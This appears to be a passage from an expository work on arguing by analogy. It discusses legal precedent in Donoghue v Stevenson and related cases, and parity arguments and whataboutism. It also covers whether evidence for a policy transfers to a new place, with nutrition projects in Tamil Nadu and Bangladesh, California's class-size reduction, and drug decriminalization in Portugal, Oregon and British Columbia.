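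*Farr v Butters*, decided in the same year as *Donoghue*, reached the opposite result. A defective crane had injured a workman, but he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. The court distinguished *Donoghue* on that ground. The difference is relevant because the manufacturer's duty rests largely on the consumer's inability to check the product.

The judges stated principles but didn't treat them as final. Lord Macmillan, also in the majority in *Donoghue*, accepted some earlier attempts to state the law as sound guides, but wrote that "their universality may require some qualification". That is close to Govier's view. But a court also has to give reasons that later courts can use, so it can't rely on a sense that two cases are alike.

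The philosopher John Horty gave an exact account of when an earlier decision binds a later court in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). It describes each case by its *factors*, which are facts that favour one side or the other. Let *W* be the factors that favoured the winner of the earlier case, and *L* those that favoured the loser. Let *W*′ and *L*′ be the factors that favour the corresponding sides in the new case. In the simpler of two versions that Horty discusses, the decision binds if

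*W* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*

The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner of the earlier case and no new factor against that side. The table applies this test to simplified versions of the three cases and to an invented case in which a customer buys ginger beer directly from the manufacturer.

| | Ginger beer (*Donoghue*) | Lift (*Haseldine*) | Crane (*Farr*) | Ginger beer bought from the manufacturer |
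|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the injured person: the defendant was careless | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For: harm was foreseeable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For: there was no reasonable chance to examine the product or repair | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Against: the two had no contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Against: the injured person knew of the defect | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does *Donoghue* bind? | | Yes | No | Yes |

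The crane case fails both conditions, so a court can decide against the workman without contradicting *Donoghue*, though it doesn't have to. The direct sale also differs from *Donoghue*, but the difference favours the customer, so the earlier decision applies even more strongly.

The test depends on the list of factors. The engineers' lawyer might propose another factor in their favour, that they had repaired the lift but not made it. If this belongs on the list, *L*′ has a member that *L* lacks, and *Donoghue* no longer binds. The court can't use the formula to decide whether it belongs there. It has to ask whether people need less protection from careless repairers than from careless manufacturers, and it's hard to see why they would.

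In Horty's other version, an earlier decision applies to a new case if the new case has the factors that the earlier court gave as its reason. If the court in *Donoghue* had mentioned only carelessness and the lack of a chance to examine the bottle, its decision could also bind later courts in cases where harm was hard to foresee. A later court may add an exception to the rule when a case has a new factor that weighs against the side that won earlier, provided that the revised rule still gives the right results in the earlier cases. A determination rule doesn't allow such exceptions, because it fixes the outcome once the listed factors are the same.

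### Replying to a parity argument

Outside the courts, people have more ways to reply to a demand for equal treatment. In 2009 David Nutt, who chaired the British government's advisory council on drugs, compared taking ecstasy with riding horses. He estimated that riding leads to serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. He used the comparison to ask why society tolerates the risk of riding but punishes people for taking ecstasy. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, said he was trivialising the dangers of drugs.

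One reply is to reject the judgement about the source case and say that riding should be illegal too. Few people would say this about riding, but it would be consistent. In Waller's example, a vegetarian asks her friend whether smarter and stronger extraterrestrials would be entitled to eat human beings. She expects the friend to say no, but the friend could say yes and keep eating meat.

The more common reply is to point to a relevant difference. For example, legal ecstasy might attract many more users, including people with undiagnosed heart conditions, whereas riding is expensive and often supervised. This would be relevant, but it is a prediction and needs its own evidence. Nutt's defenders could answer that legal sellers would at least know what was in the pills. Pointing out that ecstasy is illegal and riding isn't would not answer the argument, because the dispute is about whether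 the law should treat them differently.

A third possibility is to offer a rival parallel. Smith could have compared ecstasy with amphetamines, which are chemically related to it and also illegal. Macagno shows that changing the source case can reverse an argument's conclusion. Socrates argued against choosing public officials by lot by comparing it to choosing athletes by lot. Comparing it to choosing the winner of a lottery prize would instead support the practice. A modern defender might compare it to choosing a jury. None of these parallels settles the question until someone explains whether public office requires special skill, as athletics does, or benefits from ordinary people's judgement, as a jury is supposed to.

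Finally, people can accept that the two cases should be treated equally. They often still have to choose how, because there can be more than one way to do it. If alcohol does more harm than a banned drug, a government could make their treatment more equal by relaxing the ban or by restricting alcohol. Someone who wants the drug to be legal therefore needs a further reason to relax the ban rather than restrict alcohol.

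### When "what about" is a fair objection

When Americans criticised the Soviet Union's treatment of political prisoners, Soviet officials would sometimes ask about the lynching of Black Americans. People now call this kind of reply *whataboutism*. Lynching was real and terrible, and it gave listeners a reason to ask whether the American government was applying its principles at home, but it did not justify the Soviet prison camps.

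Whether such a reply is fair depends on what the speaker concludes from it. The speaker can fairly conclude that both cases deserve condemnation, or that the critic is inconsistent. It may also be fair to conclude that the critic's stated principle isn't the real reason for the complaint, though an inconsistent critic may only be ignorant or biased. But the critic's inconsistency doesn't make the original criticism false. The charge of inconsistency also fails if the cases differ in a relevant way, or if the critic has condemned both on other occasions.

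The objection is strongest against people whose job is to treat cases alike. If a regulator fines one water company for dumping sewage and ignores another that does exactly the same, the first company has a fair complaint. The regulator may have a good answer, such as having too few inspectors to pursue both at once. If it doesn't, it should treat them equally, which it can do by fining the second company too.

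## Whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another

"It worked there, so it will work here" is a predictive parallel, and sometimes the evidence about the source case is excellent. In a *randomised trial*, researchers choose at random who gets a policy, then compare them with those who don't. A well-run trial can leave little doubt that the policy helped some of the people who took part, but it doesn't show whether the policy would help anyone else.

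Cartwright (2010), in *Will this policy work for you?*, argued that people who rely on trials often confuse three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A trial is good evidence for the first, but a government needs evidence for the third. One of her examples is Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers on conditions such as attending prenatal care and sending their children to school. About thirty countries later adopted conditional payments. Santiago Levy, who created Progresa, said that such a programme would obviously fail in many of the places that wanted one, in some cases because the clinics people would have had to visit didn't exist.

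### What a trial shows

Cartwright writes the causal principle behind a trial's result as

*Y* = *α* + *βX* + *W*

*Y* is one person's outcome, and *X* is 1 if that person gets the policy and 0 if not. *α* is the person's starting point, *W* is what other causes add, and *β* is what the policy adds. If the group that got the policy does better on average, *β* can't be zero for everyone. The policy therefore has a *causal role*, meaning it helps produce the outcome in that place.

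To expect the same result elsewhere, a government has to make two further claims. The first is that the policy can play the same causal role there, which depends on local institutions, habits and technology. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) compares populations to three toasters she found on sale in Oxford. All three do the same job, but their internal mechanisms differ, and she sees no reason to assume that two societies are more alike than two toasters.

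The other claim is that the policy's support factors are present. These are much like the critical factors in Bartha's test. They determine the size of *β*, so *β* differs from person to person. A trial measures only the average *β*, which depends on how common each combination of support factors was among its participants. A second population will have the same average if each combination is as common there as in the trial. Otherwise, Cartwright says, a match between the two averages would be "an accident of the numbers".

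### Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a nutrition project with a loan from the World Bank. Local women weighed small children every month and taught mothers how to feed them. Children who were severely malnourished or growing too slowly ate extra food at the project's centres. According to the World Bank's *Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994), malnutrition among participating children fell by 14.4 to 20.9 percentage points over five to eight years. The evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas.

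The evaluators had no untouched areas to use as a proper control, so they relied on figures from nearby districts and from India as a whole, and allowed for rising incomes. By one measure, malnutrition fell by 1.25 to 2.43 points a year in the project areas, against about 0.7 points nationally. That is good evidence that the project worked, though weaker than a trial would have given.

The Bank modelled a project in Bangladesh on this one and approved the money in 1995. British aid officials had doubted the approach and wanted to understand Bangladeshi malnutrition better first. The Bank commissioned a video to make the case and sent Bangladeshi officials to see the projects in Tamil Nadu and Indonesia. The new project eventually reached 59 of the country's 480 sub-districts.

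The World Bank's *Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) compares five evaluations. Researchers from Dhaka and Tufts universities carried out the project's own evaluation. Three more came from the charity Save the Children, the Bangladeshi planning ministry and two doctoral students at Cambridge. The fifth was the Bank's reanalysis of the existing data.

| Evaluation | Findings on children's malnutrition and growth |
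|---|---|
| The project's own | Severe malnutrition fell by 61% and moderate malnutrition rose by 21% between 1996 and 2003. The gap between project and other areas was significant only at the midterm |
| Save the Children | Severe malnutrition: 11% in project areas, 12% elsewhere. Moderate: 35% and 36% |
| Planning ministry | Severe: 14% in both. Moderate: 13% and 12.9% |
| Cambridge | No significant weight gain among children who got extra food |
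| World Bank | At the end, severe malnutrition was 0.2 points lower than in matched areas, and moderate malnutrition 1.2 points lower. Severely malnourished children who got extra food gained weight |

The evaluators largely agree that the project did little or nothing to reduce child malnutrition overall, and it missed its targets by a long way. They disagree about whether every part of it failed, because the Bank found that extra food helped the children who needed it most. Without comparison areas, the project might have looked like a success. Pregnant women in the project areas gained as much weight as its planners had hoped, but so did pregnant women elsewhere. The early monitoring figures looked so good that the Bank started preparing a national version before it had the midterm results.

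There is less agreement about why the project failed. Cartwright gives two reasons, drawing on Save the Children and on Howard White, who wrote the Bank's assessment. First, families often gave a child the project's food instead of the usual meal, and someone else got the usual meal. Second, the project taught mothers, but mothers often didn't control the family's food. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and a sizeable minority of mothers lived with a mother-in-law, who ran the women's side of the household.

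The World Bank assessment supports part of this. It criticises the project's designers for neglecting husbands and mothers-in-law, whom the planning document mentioned once each, compared with 35 mentions of mothers. But the main reasons it gives are poor training and mothers' lack of resources. When evaluators showed growth charts to ten of the project's workers, none could recognise adequate growth. Nearly 70 per cent of the children who qualified for extra food weren't getting it. In the project areas, 94 per cent of women knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53 per cent did. Women with farm work or children to look after found it especially difficult.

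So the mother-in-law is probably only part of the explanation. Cartwright's address also gives no evidence about who bought and served the food in Tamil Nadu, and without it nobody can be sure that the two places differed in this. They clearly differed in other ways. Workers in Tamil Nadu had sixty days of training before they started, and close supervision afterwards. Children there ate the extra food at the centres, whereas in Bangladesh at least a quarter of the children ate it at home, against the project's rules.

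### The level of description

Suppose, however, that Cartwright is right about who controlled the food. She asks what general principle the planners could have carried from India to Bangladesh, and considers three:

1. Teaching mothers and supplying food improves children's nutrition.
2. Teaching mothers and giving children *extra* food improves children's nutrition.
3. Better knowledge improves a child's nutrition when the people who have it give the child extra food, control what the family buys and how it is shared out, and put the child's interests first.

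According to her, the first principle was true in Tamil Nadu and false in Bangladesh. The second allows for families who replaced a meal with the project's food, but still depends on mothers being in charge of the food. The third could be true in both places. If it is, the planners copied "teach mothers", which was only the local form of a more general policy, "teach whoever controls the food".

Cartwright compares this to geometry. An object that nothing pushes or pulls moves along a great circle, like the equator, on a sphere and in a straight line on a flat surface. "It takes the shortest path" is true of both surfaces, but someone who had studied only spheres would be wrong to expect great circles everywhere. Similarly, teaching grandmothers in Bangladesh might be the counterpart of teaching mothers in Tamil Nadu, even though teaching mothers looks like the closer match.

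An action can also fit two general descriptions with opposite expected effects. Cartwright discusses a worry among British social workers about pressing fathers to attend parenting classes. The classes may give some fathers useful information. But in a community where people think childcare is not men's business, attending may publicly humiliate a father, who may then become violent. Success with the first group would be poor evidence about how the classes would affect the second.

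More general descriptions hold in more places but give less guidance. "Help families to feed their children better" is good advice in any country, but it doesn't specify how. "Teach whoever controls the food" is more useful, but somebody still has to find out who that is. White, for example, learned about the influence of mothers-in-law in Bangladesh by reading anthropologists.

### Calculating the effect in a new place

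Even when a parallel holds, the policy may have a larger or smaller effect in the new place. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can calculate the new effect from the old results. In its simplest form, their *transport formula* is

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

*P* stands for probabilities in the place that held the trial, and *P*\* for probabilities in the new place. The expression do(*x*) means that someone sets the policy to *x*, as in a trial, instead of observing people who happen to have it. The variable *z* divides the population into groups. The formula multiplies the chance of outcome *y* in each group in the trial by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the results.

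In an invented example, a nutrition programme raises the share of well-nourished children from 50 to 70 per cent in households where the child's carer controls the family's food. In other households, the share is 50 per cent with or without the programme.

| | Trial region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Children whose carer controls the food | 80% | 30% |
| Well nourished with the programme | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% | 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56% |
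| Well nourished without it | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of the programme | 16 points | 6 points |

A minister in the new region who knows only the trial's average would expect 16 points and get 6. The programme has the same effect on each kind of household in both regions, but the new region has fewer households that it can help.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Within each group, the programme would produce the same results in both places.
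- The trial included people from every group found in the new place, and the researchers recorded who was in which.
- Someone knows how large each group is in the new place.
- The programme itself doesn't change the size of the groups.

The first assumption is usually the hardest to defend. If wells in the new region are dirty, and children there lose much of what they eat to diarrhoea, the programme may add fewer than 20 points even where carers control the food. The researchers would have to include clean water in *z* as well, and they can't learn that from the formula without knowing something about what makes children malnourished.

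The trial doesn't show that teaching whoever controls the food would produce the full 20 points everywhere, because its teachers taught only carers. A grandmother who controls the food may be more or less willing than a mother to change how the family eats.

### Tennessee and California

The last assumption on the list was a serious problem for one of the most expensive school reforms in American history. The reform began with an unusually good trial, which Tennessee started in 1985. According to *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness* (Thompson, 2009), the trial involved 79 schools and around 7,000 young children. Researchers randomly assigned the children to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or ordinary classes of about 22 to 25, some of which had an extra teaching assistant. Children in small classes did better in reading and mathematics, and poor and minority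 children benefited most.

California's primary classes were then the largest in the country, averaging 29 pupils. In July 1996, about six weeks before most schools reopened, the state offered schools $650 for every pupil in a class of 20 or fewer, from kindergarten to third grade (roughly ages five to nine). The official evaluation, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), reports that schools needed about 18,000 new classrooms at very short notice. Some turned libraries, laboratories and assembly stages into classrooms, and others took rooms from special education.

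Teachers were scarce too. Within three years the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46 per cent, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8 per cent before the reform to 12.5 per cent in its second year. Most of these teachers went to schools with the most disadvantaged children, whom small classes had helped most in Tennessee.

A forecaster using the transport formula, with *z* as the teacher's qualifications, needed to know how many qualified teachers California would have after the reform created thousands of extra classes. A forecaster who looked up the figures for 1995–96 might have concluded that nearly every child in the state had a fully qualified teacher, which was true only until the reform began.

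Thompson argues that this kind of failure is easier to predict than most because the policy itself worsens the problem, as it did with California's shortage of teachers and classrooms. In other cases, a policy may fail because of something already present in the new place, which outsiders can easily miss. Cartwright, in *Will Your Policy Work?*, puts the first-year increase in the number of California classes at 28 per cent. On 65,714 existing classes, that comes to about 18,400 new ones, each of which needed a teacher and a room. State officials could have calculated this before the vote.

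"Class size reduction" also meant different things in the two states. Taking the middle of each range, Tennessee cut classes from about 24 pupils to 15, and California from about 29 to 20. California's cut matched Tennessee's if children benefit from having nine fewer classmates. But they may benefit instead from being in a class of about 15, where it is hard to avoid taking part, and most of California's "small" classes were closer in size to Tennessee's ordinary classes than to its small ones. Bohrnstedt and Stecher recommended that the state test classes of 15 or fewer in its poorest schools.

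The evidence that smaller classes failed in California is less clear than philosophers often suggest. Cartwright writes that they generally failed to improve results there and sometimes made them worse, but Bohrnstedt and Stecher called their own findings on achievement "inconclusive". They found a small advantage for third-graders in small classes in 1998, but by 2001 almost every school had joined the programme, so there was hardly anyone left to compare them with.

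In *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020) compared year groups that had spent different lengths of time in small classes. They estimate that the small classes themselves raised mathematics scores by 0.11 standard deviations, a modest but useful gain. They attribute a further 0.16 to an effect that a trial in a few schools could not have detected. Smaller classes drew children out of private schools, and average scores rose because these newcomers tended to do well and probably helped their classmates.

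Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) also studied the shortage of qualified teachers and found that it reduced the benefits of smaller classes, particularly in schools with many poor and minority pupils. Cartwright compares support factors to the ingredients of a pancake: without eggs you get no pancake at all, not three-quarters of one. That may be true of an individual class whose teacher can't teach, but most teachers in the state were still qualified, and the shortage seems to have removed only part of the benefit statewide.

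### More trials or a closer look

Supporters of trials can reply that the remedy for one unrepresentative trial is more trials in more varied places. If small classes help in farm country, in rich suburbs and in cities where few children speak English at home, the next state has better reason to expect them to help there too. A bad result in any of these places would be a warning. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, whom Cartwright quotes, suggest that anyone who analyses data for a living probably believes that differences between cases are "limited enough" for the past to be a guide.

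Cartwright answers that people would choose the wrong places for the trials. To prepare for California, they might choose one state with many pupils who don't speak English, another with a technology industry and a third on the Pacific coast. All three resemble California, but if they all had plenty of teachers, the trials would succeed and California would still run short of teachers. If the results were mixed, officials might reject a policy that works well under the right conditions. Mixed results are common. In a review of workplace safety regulations, one trial found that they reduced fatal injuries and another found that they increased them.

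Even a trial in California could have missed the problem. If only a few schools had reduced class sizes, they could have found enough good teachers. This is her strongest point, because the shortage appeared only when the whole state acted at once. Her point about choosing the wrong places is weaker, because researchers who recorded teachers' qualifications in each trial would learn how much those qualifications matter, which is what the transport formula requires.

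She says California needed a *causal model* of its own reform, setting out everything the policy required there and everything it would disturb. She accepts that a good trial gives more certainty than a good model, but says that it is certainty "about the wrong conclusion". However, there are no manuals for building such a model, as there are for running a trial. Asked how anyone can be confident that a modeller has got it right, she answers, "I do not know." A defender of trials could fairly add that officials who want a reform will tend to build models in which it succeeds.

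In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) advise planners to draw every step between the policy and its intended result, then look for evidence about each one in their own setting. Planners should ask which support factors the step needs, what could stop it (a *derailer*) or weaken it (a *detractor*), and what could protect it (a *safeguard*). California's shortage of teachers looks more like a detractor than the absence of a necessary support factor. Cartwright and her colleagues also say that several studies in a range of settings "will be helpful" if the settings are similar in the right ways, a position closer to that of the defenders of trials than the one in her earlier work.

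Planners don't usually calculate a figure because they seldom have good grounds for the probabilities a formula requires. Under the guide, they judge whether the evidence for each step is strong or weak, and trust the whole chain no more than its weakest step. A missing support factor counts against the policy, while a lack of evidence about one only limits how confident anyone should be.

The main example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. One step in the causal chain is that shops raise their prices and people buy less. People may buy less because they notice the higher price and would rather keep their money. Or the higher price may remind them of the government's health warnings, which works only if they remember the warnings, connect them with the tax and care about their health. If another country copied the tax without the warnings, the tax could not reduce purchases in this second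 way.

An earlier step was that manufacturers would raise their prices when they had to pay the tax. Some found cheaper ways to make the drinks and didn't need to raise prices as much. Cartwright and her colleagues doubt that anyone could have guarded against that.

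## Drug decriminalization in Portugal and Oregon

Humphreys observes in *The Rise and Fall of Pacific Northwest Drug Policy Reform, 2020-2024* that Americans seldom bring up Portugal in policy debates unless the subject is drugs. Portugal stopped treating drug possession as a crime in 2001, and its drug problems eased in the years that followed. In November 2020 Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which also decriminalized possession. Supporters of decriminalization used to cite Portugal as an example, and many expected similar results in Oregon. Overdose deaths rose instead, and in 2024 the state legislature made possession a crime again. Opponents of decriminalization now cite Oregon in much the same way.

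### The two laws

Possessing drugs for personal use is still illegal in Portugal, but as an administrative offence rather than a crime. Police can confiscate the drugs and send the person to a *dissuasion commission*, a panel from several professions that assesses the person's health and recommends treatment where it seems necessary. According to Humphreys, a commission can fine people who don't comply, or take away the professional licences of those who refuse treatment.

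Decriminalization was one of 13 strategies in Portugal's 1999 national plan. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, lists others, including better health care and a doubling of public spending on prevention and treatment over five years. An earlier study had found that the 2001 law reduced drug-related deaths, but Spencer doubts that the study's figures separate the law's effect from that of the whole plan.

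In Vital City's *Portland, Portugal and the Lessons of Decriminalization*, a campaigner who sat on the council overseeing Measure 110's grants writes that the number of people with addictions in Portugal fell from 100,000 to 25,000, and that the country now has the lowest rate of drug deaths in western Europe.

Measure 110 took effect on 1 February 2021. *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose* (Joshi, Rivera and colleagues, 2023) describes its terms. Possessing a small amount of any drug now carried a fine of at most $100, which the state waived if the person completed a health assessment within 45 days. The measure also directed hundreds of millions of dollars in cannabis tax revenue to treatment and other services.

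Very little of this worked as planned in Oregon. More than 90 per cent of people who got a ticket ignored it, and so few rang the assessment line that it cost the state about $7,000 a call. Sixteen months after the law took effect, the council had not awarded any of the main grants.

Humphreys says reformers in the region promoted their policies by promising to reduce drug problems, as many people believed Portugal had done. A report on Portugal from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had influenced many of them. When support for Measure 110 collapsed, its backers paid for Oregon legislators to visit Portugal. The campaigner writing in Vital City went on a similar trip with 24 Oregonians and heard a legislator ask João Goulão, an architect of the Portuguese policy, whether Portugal coerced people into treatment. Goulão answered, "We persuade but do not coerce."

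The campaigner concluded that Portugal had overcome its opioid crisis "without a single stick", which is hard to reconcile with the fines and confiscations. Goulão may have meant only that nobody has to accept treatment, but an electrician who could lose a licence for refusing it is under some pressure to accept.

### Which differences matter

Before voting, Oregonians needed an explanation of Portugal's success. A common one is that people seek help more readily when they don't fear prosecution, and that the police send others to a commission, which can refer them to treatment because places are available. On this account, fewer people then use drugs dangerously, and fewer die. The table shows the differences between Portugal and Oregon that affect this explanation.

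| | Portugal after 2001 | Oregon under Measure 110 | Does the difference affect the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | A commission, which can impose civil penalties | A ticket with a phone number, which most people ignored | Yes. Few people got from the police to treatment |
| Treatment | Substantial services already, and a plan to double spending | Last among US states for access in 2020, and most new money came after August 2022 | Yes. People who wanted treatment often had to wait |
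| Policing | Police confiscate drugs and refer people to the commission | Officers had no training in the new system and often ignored public drug use | Yes. Referral starts with the police |
| Drug supply | Mainly heroin, with little fentanyl even now | Fentanyl spread as the law took effect | Yes, for deaths. Each use is more dangerous |
| Health insurance | Everyone has access to health care | No guarantee, though public insurance for poorer people is fairly good | Partly. It helps people pay for treatment but doesn't create places |
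| Level of government | A country | One state among 50 | Possibly. People could come from other states to use drugs |

Spencer checked whether visitors to Oregon accounted for the rise in deaths. He estimated that the measure caused 181 extra deaths among Oregon residents in 2021 and 196 among all people who died in the state, so visitors explain little of the rise.

Oregon also had less punishment to remove. Humphreys notes that it had already become almost impossible to go to prison there for possession, although police still made arrests. He also suggests that Portuguese families put more pressure on relatives to stop using drugs. That pressure would be difficult to measure and even more difficult to reproduce elsewhere.

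Humphreys says that Oregon's advocates chose not to adopt anything comparable to Portugal's commissions, and quotes a Cato scholar who was pleased that nobody could now use criminal penalties to force drug users into treatment: "That is a feature, not a bug." A person can reasonably hold that view on grounds of liberty, but someone who rejects part of Portugal's policy has less reason to promise the same results.

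### One word for four policies

"Decriminalization" is an accurate name for both laws, because both governments stopped prosecuting people for possession. But the name doesn't describe what happened next to someone whom the police found with drugs, which was more important for forecasting the effect on addiction.

The term "decriminalization" also covers at least two other arrangements. In February 2021, Washington's Supreme Court struck down the state's possession law, so possession immediately became legal and people could not even be ticketed for it. The legislature then restored a criminal penalty, lighter than the old one, which took effect in July. In 2023, British Columbia began a trial in which adults could carry up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs. Police were not supposed to arrest them or take the drugs, and gave out treatment information to people who asked for it.

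A voter who heard that "decriminalization worked in Portugal" could know that a ballot measure would decriminalize drugs without knowing whether it resembled the Portuguese policy. Assuming that the two policies are alike because they share a name is Thorndike's jingle fallacy, and voters can make this mistake even if nobody is dishonest.

### Did Measure 110 cause more deaths?

Oregon's overdose death rate rose from 18.7 per 100,000 people in 2020 to 31.1 in 2022. To find out whether Measure 110 was responsible, researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. Several used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other states whose overdose deaths had closely followed Oregon's before the law. In Joshi and colleagues' version, Montana makes up 27 per cent of the mix. A synthetic control also relies on a parallel, since it assumes that the mix would have kept resembling Oregon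 if Measure 110 had not passed.

| Study | Period | Estimated effect on deaths in Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer | February to December 2021 | 181 more, a rise of 23% |
| Joshi and colleagues | February 2021 to March 2022 | About 11 more a month, which could be chance |
| Zoorob and colleagues, ignoring fentanyl | 2021 and 2022 | About 310 more |
| Zoorob and colleagues, allowing for fentanyl | 2021 and 2022 | About 87 fewer, with a range from 289 fewer to 117 more |
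| Hall and colleagues | 2021 to 2023 | About 1,186 more |

Spencer counted 977 accidental overdose deaths in Oregon and estimated 796 for the synthetic version. To check the result, he repeated the analysis as if each of the other states in his comparison had changed its law instead. None differed as much from its own synthetic version as Oregon did.

Joshi and colleagues ran a similar check and reached a different conclusion. They included suicides and other overdose deaths, and found that Oregon's monthly rate was 0.268 per 100,000 people higher than expected. But 12 of the 49 other places they tested had a result at least as unusual. They reported no evidence that the law had changed the death rate, which is a weaker finding than evidence that it hadn't. Spencer's figure works out at about 16 extra deaths a month and theirs at about 11, so the two studies disagree mainly about whether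 chance could explain the gap, and less about its size.

A more serious objection concerned fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, which had spread across the United States from east to west. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) date its surge in Oregon to the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. Most other states had seen their surge earlier. If fentanyl was going to push up deaths in Oregon anyway, the synthetic version of Oregon would have stopped resembling the real state just when it was needed to measure the law's effect.

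Zoorob and colleagues measured fentanyl's spread by its share of the drug samples that police sent to laboratories. When they adjusted for that spread, the increase in deaths disappeared. They also considered whether decriminalization had attracted fentanyl to Oregon, but fentanyl surged in all four neighbouring states at about the same time. The upper end of their range is still 117 extra deaths, so their result doesn't show that the law was harmless.

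*Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* (Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa, 2026) responds that the share of police samples containing fentanyl is a poor measure of its supply, because decriminalization may have changed what police seized. Suppose police send in 100 samples, 20 of which contain fentanyl. If they later send in the same 20 but only 40 of the others, fentanyl's share rises from 20 to 33 per cent even though no more fentanyl has reached the state. An analyst who adjusts for that rise will remove some of the law's own effect from the estimate.

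According to City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, Hall and colleagues still found an increase in deaths when they measured fentanyl by reports per person. They found no equivalent increase in California, Nevada or Idaho, although fentanyl had reached those states too. These findings are the best evidence so far that Measure 110 caused deaths.

The dispute over Oregon's law continues. Webster's *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"* describes a study from April 2026 that looked for the month when each state's trend in deaths changed. In Oregon this was December 2019, more than a year before the law took effect, when deaths jumped by 29 per cent and began rising by 3 per cent a month. The researchers detected no further harm from the law. The early start shows that something else was driving deaths up, but it can't rule out that the law made the rise steeper.

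Both sides also rely on Washington, which is weaker evidence for each than it might seem. Zoorob and colleagues point out that deaths there rose faster after criminal penalties returned in July 2021. Hall and colleagues estimate 1,895 extra deaths in Washington from 2021 to 2023. Possession was a crime for most of that period, but arrests for it in 2022 were 90 per cent below their 2020 level. Washington is therefore a poor test of whether recriminalization saves lives, and the 1,895 deaths, if the estimate is right, are better evidence of the effects of a sharp drop in enforcement than of decriminalization as a legal change.

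### How the experiments ended

Oregon's legislature repealed the main part of Measure 110 in early 2024, by 51 votes to 7 in the House and 21 to 8 in the Senate. From that September, possession was a misdemeanour carrying up to six months in jail, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Legislators also put another $250 million into health services. They were responding to deaths and also to many Oregonians' anger about people smoking fentanyl in the street. Polls in 2023 found that 56 per cent wanted to repeal the whole measure.

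Public drug use also turned opinion against decriminalization in British Columbia, where the government made using drugs in public a crime again in May 2024. The province let the rest of the trial expire on 31 January 2026. Global News' *B.C. ends three-year drug decriminalization pilot program* (2026) reports that the health minister, Josie Osborne, said the trial had not delivered the results the government hoped for.

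*B.C. Decriminalization Results* (Monika M, 2026) summarises a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. Police recorded 39 per cent fewer possession incidents than expected from the earlier trend, and the number rose again when public use became a crime in May 2024. Monthly deaths averaged 4.05 per 100,000 people aged 12 and over before the trial, 4.27 during its first 15 months and 3.37 after the May 2024 change. Deaths during those 15 months were 19 per cent below the earlier trend in British Columbia and 25 per cent below it in Ontario, which had not changed its drug laws, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no change.

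*B.C. drug deaths hit lowest level since before pandemic* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that by May 2026 monthly deaths in British Columbia were about 55 per cent below their December 2023 peak. Deaths also fell in provinces such as Ontario, where possession had been a crime all along, so British Columbia's decline alone is weak evidence that recriminalization reduced deaths.

The lack of guaranteed health care can't be the only reason decriminalization disappointed in North America, because it also disappointed in British Columbia, where everyone is guaranteed care. But the province, like Oregon, had nothing comparable to Portugal's commissions. In a commentary on the study, Alexis Crabtree and Alissa Greer wrote that decriminalization may have removed one barrier to care without making sure that people could get it.

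### Three explanations of what went wrong

Critics say the model failed. Public, an online magazine, argues that reformers promised to save lives, not merely to do no harm. Reformers said arrests were killing people by scaring them away from treatment and by putting them in jail, where they lost their tolerance for drugs. If the studies are split between no effect and more deaths, that promise failed. That is a fair test, and British Columbia's results point the same way. Oregon and British Columbia are both evidence against the claim that removing penalties will by itself save many lives. They provide much less evidence about commissions and well-funded clinics, because neither place had them.

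Many reformers reply that Oregon never copied Portugal. The table supports them, but this defence is easy to abuse, since no two policies are identical and anyone can find a missing element after a failure. It is more convincing when that element was already part of the explanation for the original success, as treatment and the commissions were. However, anyone could see in 2020 that Measure 110 set up no commissions, and Oregon's shortage of treatment was well known. If commissions and treatment were essential, promising Portuguese results was a bad argument at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards.

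Another defence is that fentanyl and the pandemic overwhelmed any good the policy did. Deaths involving illicit fentanyl rose by 94 per cent in the western United States between July 2019 and December 2020, according to *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere*. The pandemic emptied city streets, which made drug use more visible, and by 2022 Portland had fewer police officers than at any time in 30 years. Humphreys argues that because fentanyl is much more dangerous than heroin and people use it more often, it would cause many more overdoses than heroin even if a policy made each use 90 per cent less likely to end in one.

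That may well excuse Oregon, but it also weakens the case for citing Portugal. A state that decriminalizes drugs today will probably have fentanyl too, so Portugal's record with heroin is a poor guide to how many people will die.

These explanations could all be true. Measure 110 could have lacked the most useful parts of Portugal's policy, coincided with the spread of fentanyl, and also caused some deaths that the old law would have prevented.

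### Using Oregon as a warning

Opponents who cite Oregon against decriminalization everywhere are also predicting by analogy. *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an article in City Journal, makes a general claim in its title and supports it with results from Oregon and Washington. As with Portugal, whether the parallel holds depends on why the policy turned out as it did in those states and whether the same causes are present in the place being compared.

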